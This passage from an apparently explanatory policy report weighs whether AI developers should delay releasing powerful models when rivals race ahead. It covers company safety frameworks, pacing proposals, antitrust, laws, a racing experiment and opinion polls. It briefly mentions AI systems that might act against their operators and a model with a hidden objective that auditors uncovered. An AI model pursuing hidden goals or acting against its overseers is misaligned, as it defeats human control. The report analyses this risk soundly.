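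Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But unlike outside critics, the sources know the models first-hand, and both companies' replies were consistent with much of what the sources said. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that its responsibility begins in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow time to improve security.

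Some insiders favour a compromise: the strongest models would stay inside the companies, and outsiders would use them only through products for business, science or mathematics. A hospital could receive a drug candidate without access to the system that designed it. This would limit misuse and preserve some of the medical benefit. It would not make the models easier to control inside the companies, where the models' most sensitive work is research on their successors.

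## What companies and governments have committed to

AI companies wrote most of the rules on when they may release or use a new model. The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the tests they run and the safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable. The medical research company is a hard case for any such framework because the company's checks are incomplete and a less careful rival is about six months from launching. Anthropic once promised to wait in that position but has since dropped the promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave the decision largely to their own judgement, and the main laws in the United States and Europe also leave it largely to the companies.

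### The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The version in force in early 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The policy consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which required Anthropic to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its safety procedures, regardless of what rivals were doing.

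Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped this promise, explaining that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold that would trigger it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

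Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. A single company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards. RAND had concluded that security that could stop the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The main argument in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. The change affects what Anthropic will do about future models, when pausing might harm the company much more.

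### What Anthropic now promises

The current policy, from July 2026, contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
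| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Delay until its own safeguards reduce risk at least as much as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

If Anthropic were in the medical research company's position, neither promise to delay would apply. It would not have a clear lead, because a rival is six months away, and that rival is not careful. The model would also have to be "highly capable," which means either that it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A system that could only do medical research wouldn't qualify, however dangerous it was.

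In a close race with a careless rival, Anthropic decides case by case. It can still pause, which it made explicit in April 2026 after readers found the wording unclear. But it has to explain its decision. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the most dangerous ones it uses internally. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a much more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

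Anthropic's policy sets requirements for the company if it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk but goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway. In a report, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about rivals plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide.

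These procedures make it harder for one executive to rush a launch. At least 200 employees see the full risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously. But outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers can't judge it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the board may decide before then. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and a new version can take effect the day it is published. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

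### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to a promise to wait. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends which safeguards to require, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the decision.

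The framework led OpenAI to slow Astra's development in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the effects. The company stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, and kept many research tasks on hold while it moved them to more secure systems. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI also concluded that it needed to extend the framework because the risks of developing and testing models internally were growing.

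In April 2025 OpenAI also said it might adjust the framework's requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this exception.

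As OpenAI announced it, the clause applies only after the rival has released its system, so a company with the same rule could not use it to justify launching first. But OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions are met and when a risk is "sufficiently" low. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, welcomed the new structure but criticized OpenAI for never saying how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

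In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter suggested that this might apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This makes it easier for the careful developer to wait for better verification, because it gains an ally and loses a competitor. But the promise applies only if OpenAI accepts that the other project is careful enough, and it does not help OpenAI decide what to do about a careless rival. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise, although it and Anthropic both say they are close to building such systems.

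### Google DeepMind's conditions

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company prepares a safety case for a model that reaches one of these levels, and makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body has approved it. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

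In the framework, Google DeepMind also argues that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and says it may not adopt them unless others do. This leaves it more freedom than OpenAI's clause does, because Google DeepMind does not promise to announce a decision to go without these safeguards or to stay safer than its rivals.

### Whether a safety promise should depend on rivals

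The companies' argument is strongest when the danger is misuse. If a terrorist can get the same dangerous instructions from a rival's system, a developer that refuses to provide them may prevent little harm. It would lose customers and influence for a small gain in safety. The argument is much weaker for systems that might act against their operators, because each such system adds to the risk of disaster.

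Suppose a careless rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second developer whose system has an independent 1% chance adds only about 0.9 percentage points to the total, which may look acceptable next to the 10%. If five such developers reason this way, the total rises to 14.4%, though each can truthfully say that its own contribution is small. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total, which makes the problem visible but doesn't stop the total from rising.

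Critics also argue that a company can't be trusted to judge its own exceptions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has essentially given up hard limits on releasing models and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable. He still prefers an open retreat to quietly breaking the promise just before a launch. Defenders of the change point out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Critics reply that most readers took the promise to be unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so in 2023 if it meant the promise to depend on rivals.

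An unconditional promise is most valuable when it is hardest to keep, which is also when a company is most likely to change it. A conditional promise may last longer, but it only works if someone can check what rivals are doing. If three developers each promise to be careful as long as the others are, and none can check whether they are, all three may conclude that the condition has failed. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which of its commitments applies.

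### The call to pace the frontier

Several company leaders now want to change the conditions they all compete under. In June 2026 Amodei argued that laws requiring companies to publish safety information were no longer enough. He wanted binding tests for the most powerful models, like those the Federal Aviation Administration requires for aircraft. In September he called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI's abilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up.

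Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would require. Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

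Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warned that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in the lead. This concern is serious because large companies can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than small ones, and a slower race gives challengers less chance to overtake them. But pacing could still be a good idea even if leading firms profit from it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing lasts because the firms also gain from it. The design of the rules matters more, since a limit on the most capable models mostly restricts the leaders, whereas expensive paperwork for every developer would protect them.

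On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's, and raise that limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wanted shared rules partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

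OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The score is easy to compute, and outsiders could compare models tested on the same text. But it is a poor guide to danger, because a developer can make a model much better at hacking, by training it on hacking problems or giving it better tools, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The proposal also doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty, so a company that stayed below the limit would have to trust its rivals to do the same.

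### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors that agree to slow down may also break the law. US antitrust law is especially strict about agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and good intentions rarely excuse them. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Anthropic's Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed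 a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An antitrust exemption would let companies agree on a launch schedule, but it could also help them hide ordinary collusion. A safer option would be guidance confirming that companies may share test methods, report incidents and let the same outsiders inspect their models. This would help developers learn how dangerous their rivals' systems are without agreeing on launch dates.

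The companies could also slow down without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it sees its rival doing the same. Similar behaviour alone is generally not enough to prove a conspiracy, but public appeals to slow down together make it harder for the companies to argue that they acted independently. If a government required the same tests of everyone, the companies would only be obeying the law.

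### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact of September 2026, is the American government's main attempt so far to set common expectations. Under it, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors. They have to hire the auditors by the end of December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

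Neither deadline requires a company to hold back a model that its auditor considers unsafe. The accord could still make waiting easier if the auditors used the same methods at all six companies and published comparable results. A developer that put its rival's risk at 50% might learn that it was much lower. If each company chose its own auditor and kept the results private, outsiders would learn little more than that an audit had taken place.

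OpenAI has gone somewhat further with its own models. In November it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four research groups, including Apollo Research and METR, would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. It also set rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The groups could get the kind of access that helped auditors find a hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment. But OpenAI invited them, and a rival gains little reassurance unless they can publish what they find.

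### What the law requires before release

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all impose duties on developers of the most powerful models, but none requires proof that a model is safe.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025 for these models |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar to California's | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations |
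| Before release | Publish risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part | Similar to California's | Notify regulators, test the model, assess and reduce risks, and secure it |
| Proof of safety | No | No | No |
| Internal use | The developer must manage its risks and report on them | Similar to California's | Limited coverage |

The laws do more than require a report at launch. In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. AI Futures Notes raises the concern that laws of this kind delay public release without restricting internal use. The summaries partly address that concern, though they don't stop a company from using a model internally.

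The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this prohibition and followed California's approach more closely.

Europe comes closest to requiring a developer to wait. Companies that sign the code of practice accompanying the AI Act agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to give regulators a report on it. But each company proposes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and the code is voluntary. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, must still follow the Act and show compliance another way. The Act mainly covers models offered in Europe, so a developer could avoid most of the Act's duties by keeping a model inside an American laboratory.

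A law that makes companies follow their published frameworks could give legal force to a promise to wait. But the companies have put their legal commitments in separate documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties in California and Europe, while its Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. A company might therefore relax a voluntary promise without breaking the law. The separation also has a benefit, because companies would probably set easier goals if they could be fined for missing ambitious ones.

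OpenAI supports further California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. These bills would make test results more trustworthy, but only binding approval of the kind Amodei proposed would prevent a rival from launching a system with worse results.

### What would make waiting cheaper

The earlier rule for a developer with a rival shows which of these measures could change the developer's decision. As before, people die at a rate of 2.5% a year, the developer's own risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and launching first would stop the rival.

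| Rival's launch rate | Rival's risk | Acceptable risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 50% | 41% | 2 years |
| 15% a year | 50% | 36% | 3 years |
| 5% a year | 50% | 29% | 6 years |
| 30% a year | 20% | 20% | 9 years |

In this example, making the rival safer justifies a longer wait than slowing it down does. Even if the rival became six times less likely to launch in a given year, the developer should wait only about six years. If the rival's risk fell to 20%, the developer should wait as long as if it had no rival.

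Binding tests for every developer would help most, because they could reduce both the rival's risk and its chance of launching first. Enforced limits on capability would mainly slow the rival. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could help, but only once every competitor with a comparable model was already careful. OpenAI's old charter promise would help a careful developer directly if OpenAI were the rival and kept its word.

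Risk reports, transparency reports and board approvals mostly document a decision or make it more deliberate. They don't stop a competitor from taking customers from a company that waits. They can still matter when developers are mistaken about each other. In the earlier example, two companies each overestimated the other's risk and launched immediately. Accurate, comparable reports would have led both to wait more than five years.

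National rules have less effect if the nearest rival is abroad. An American testing law could force an American company to wait, but it wouldn't change how soon a Chinese competitor outside its reach is likely to launch, or how risky that competitor's system is. Anthropic therefore recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including the evidence those rules require.

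## What people choose and what they say they want

The models of racing assume that developers calculate the odds and respond sensibly to each other. Researchers have also put real people into simplified races. In the largest of these experiments, players chose the dangerous shortcut more than half the time. In polls, most people say they would rather AI companies go slowly.

### A race for two pounds

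In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and told them they ran rival technology companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and move forward one step, or develop unsafely and move 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also paid slightly more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

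Only players who won or tied were at risk. A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time had half that chance. The table shows what the payoffs imply for a race of average length (nine rounds) and how often the 338 participants chose the unsafe option after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Points for one unsafe move against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices |
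|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, both players would have done much better if both had stayed safe. But a single unsafe move was enough to beat a rival who never made one, and it carried only a ninth of the maximum risk. Players therefore had an incentive to make a few unsafe moves even in the most dangerous version. They had no incentive to play unsafe in more than half of the rounds, which in that version gave a winner about a 50% chance of losing everything.

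People played no more safely at 90% than at 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted they would. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict who would choose the unsafe option. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. About 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the small difference between the two groups' results may partly reflect who took part.

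The rival's last move mattered more. If the rival had just chosen the unsafe option, the odds that a player would do so were about 2.4 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 66%. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option if both players had been safe in the previous round, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. In a simpler version, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to take the risk. The researchers looked for all these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal. Earlier experiments with contests do support the idea that laggards become desperate, since people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win.

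A 20-minute game for a bonus of at most £5 can't show how often a company would cut corners. The players had no staff to object, no regulator and no reputation to lose, and they couldn't talk to each other or agree to slow down. Online volunteers may also behave differently from executives who have spent years thinking about these risks. The players' tendency to copy their partner's last move is more likely to apply to companies than the exact percentages are, because people also tend to do this in many other repeated games.

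The game differs most from a real AI race in that no player could harm another by being unsafe. A reckless winner lost its own money, and the loser was no worse off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back because a disaster would ruin them all. To test whether people do the same, an experiment would need a disaster that hurts every player.

### Advising the president

Policy exercises use better-informed players and richer scenarios, but they produce less data. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had started a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already achieved it and asked for the government's help.

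The players faced much the same dilemma, though they did not have to decide whether to release a particular system. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to build such a system would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

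Many players also wanted better information. They had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. A developer that wants to launch before a rival faces the same problem.

*Infinite Potential* doesn't say how many players took each side, and counts from six runs with invented intelligence reports would mean little. Rich Girven writes that the goal of RAND's exercises is "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises help identify which beliefs lead people to favour speed, but they are much less useful for forecasting what a real president would do.

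### What the public says about speed

When pollsters ask Americans to choose between speed and safety, large majorities choose safety. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a Harris poll from May 2025 in which 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% wanted companies to move quickly, even if they made mistakes.

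Gallup asked a similar question about government policy in 2025. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. This was the preference of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Only 9% of adults wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll from May 2026 in which 71% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast.

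These questions leave vague what people would give up by waiting. "Get it right the first time" is much more attractive if the delay is a month than if it is ten years. "Breakthroughs" is also an abstract word for a treatment that might save a relative. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and found that 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, while 16% expected a negative one. Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which optimists outnumbered pessimists.

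Answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a poll on 10 and 11 June 2026 that offered 1,007 likely voters different pairs of policies. One of the policies was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
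| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the same ban was 63% when people compared it with one alternative and 21% when they compared it with another, so a campaigner could accurately quote either figure. The question also made the standards sound appealing by describing them as a guard against bioweapons and loss of human control. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show they could control it. That figure probably overstates support, since people tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and this one mentioned no downside.

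These polls also cover only Americans, and people can favour stricter rules without wanting a particular company to delay a particular product.

### When the question mentions China

Americans also want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people surveyed in the spring of 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults that June, 43% called it extremely or very important and another 34% somewhat important. Neither question mentioned safety, so a person could want both leadership and strict rules. Many people want both, since 79% of the people in Gallup's survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI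 than other countries.

Change Research, a polling company, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead in AI. The published summary doesn't give the percentage. A year earlier, the company found a similar majority for rules that would make American companies less competitive.

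Mentioning China can still change some minds. America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, asked the same people twice about the pace of AI. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33% wanted policies letting Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the group called "a 14% increase". If that means percentage points, support rose from 19% to 33%, a large change for one question but still well short of a majority. In the same poll, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement to limit AI. Someone with that view might favor slowing down in principle but doubt that a joint slowdown would work.

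None of these polls describes the choice facing the medical research company. Losing a lead to China is a different danger from letting a less safe system reach the public first. A person who wants safety above all might favour launching early in the company's situation if they believed it would stop the rival.

### What AI researchers say

AI researchers know more about the systems, but surveys of them rarely ask about release dates. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, though someone who thinks safety work slows progress but is worth it would have to disagree with that statement.

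Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Many interviewees worried about progress accelerating out of public view, which is also the main argument against keeping a powerful system for internal use.

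Researchers may be less inclined than the public to hold back AI development. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed both groups on whether governments should discourage the development of AI that has experiences of its own. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), researchers averaged −0.53 and the public 0.30. The gap might differ for AI that is powerful but has no experiences. Researchers may be less worried because they understand the technology better or because their careers depend on it, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

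### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did public figures with very different politics.

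The Statement calls for a ban on building such a system at all, which goes further than delaying its launch. The ban would continue for as long as experts disagreed, so the burden of proof would fall on developers. If governments enforced it everywhere, it would stop the rival's system as well as the developer's own. A company that followed it alone would have no protection from its rivals. The medical research system would probably fall outside the ban unless it was far more capable than people in most fields.

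Both conditions are hard to measure. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) proposes asking AI experts in the United States and China what the main risks are and how best to address them. It predicts that they would currently give many contradictory answers, with no clear majority, but that opinions will converge as the risks become more apparent. Measured public support would depend on the wording of the question. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a temporary ban similar to the Statement's ranged from 21% to 63%.

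The list of signatures can't settle the matter, because a petition records only the people who agree. Pollsters choose a sample and count everyone's answer, including "no" and "not sure". If 100,000 people sign a petition, nobody knows how many others read it and declined. A random sample of 1,000 people gives a much better estimate of what the whole population thinks. (Polls that recruit volunteers from online panels, as the AI Policy Institute's did, have a milder form of the petition's problem and rely on weighting to correct it.)

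The signatures on a petition don't show how widely its view is shared. In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two later surveys that asked people whether they agreed with that sentence. In a poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed, but among 273 Harvard undergraduates only about 40% did. This gap is also a reason to be careful about treating students as typical of the public.

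Unlike an anonymous poll, a petition shows who signed it, so readers can judge the signers' expertise and interests. When some of a technology's inventors ask governments to stop developing it, that is evidence of serious concern within the field, even if most of their colleagues disagree.

### Who may accept the risk

Critics of Bostrom's surgery analogy object that a developer takes a risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. But a developer who waits in order to protect them is also deciding for other people, because some patients who would gladly have taken the chance may die in the meantime.

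Counting opinions doesn't resolve this conflict, because a poll gives everyone the same weight however much they stand to gain or lose. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, ten are dying. Releasing a system would give each of the ten a 50% chance of survival and expose the other 990 to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each. On average, it would save five people and kill 0.1. If everyone voted in their own interest, the town would reject it by 990 votes to ten. If the risk to the others were 1 in 100, the release would kill about ten people to save five, and the vote would be the same.

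People don't vote only in their own interest, and polls give mixed evidence on whether those with the most to gain from an early launch want one. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should favour launching earlier. In the Annenberg survey, 63% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to help medical research, compared with 43% of those under 30, and the older group was less likely to expect AI to harm the country overall. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. The samples and questions differed, and a person can expect benefits and still be worried. Neither organisation asked whether people would accept a higher risk of disaster in return for an earlier cure.

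Surveys are better evidence about who people think should make such decisions. In Gallup's survey, where people could choose more than one tester, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do so and 37% wanted each company to test its own. Only 16% thought each company should write its own rules. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred mandatory government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. A developer that launches on its own judgement therefore can't easily claim that the public has given it the authority to decide.

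Even a large majority in favour of a launch would not amount to informed consent. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 24% of adults had heard little or nothing about AI, and even the people who test the systems are unsure how much risk remains. A national poll also leaves out children and everyone in other countries, who could also be harmed by a pathogen or an uncontrolled system. And a majority can't accept a risk on behalf of a minority who object, at least not in the way a patient can accept a risk to their own body.

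Who should decide therefore depends partly on who would be harmed. Patients can consent to try a drug that the medical research system designs, but they can't consent on their neighbours' behalf to the chance that the system helps someone make a pathogen. A body that answers to the people exposed to that risk should decide whether to take it, but for the most dangerous systems, no single government answers to all of them. Polls could help such a body if pollsters told respondents the likely length of a delay, how many people might die because of it and the range of estimates for the risk, and reported patients' answers separately from everyone else's.
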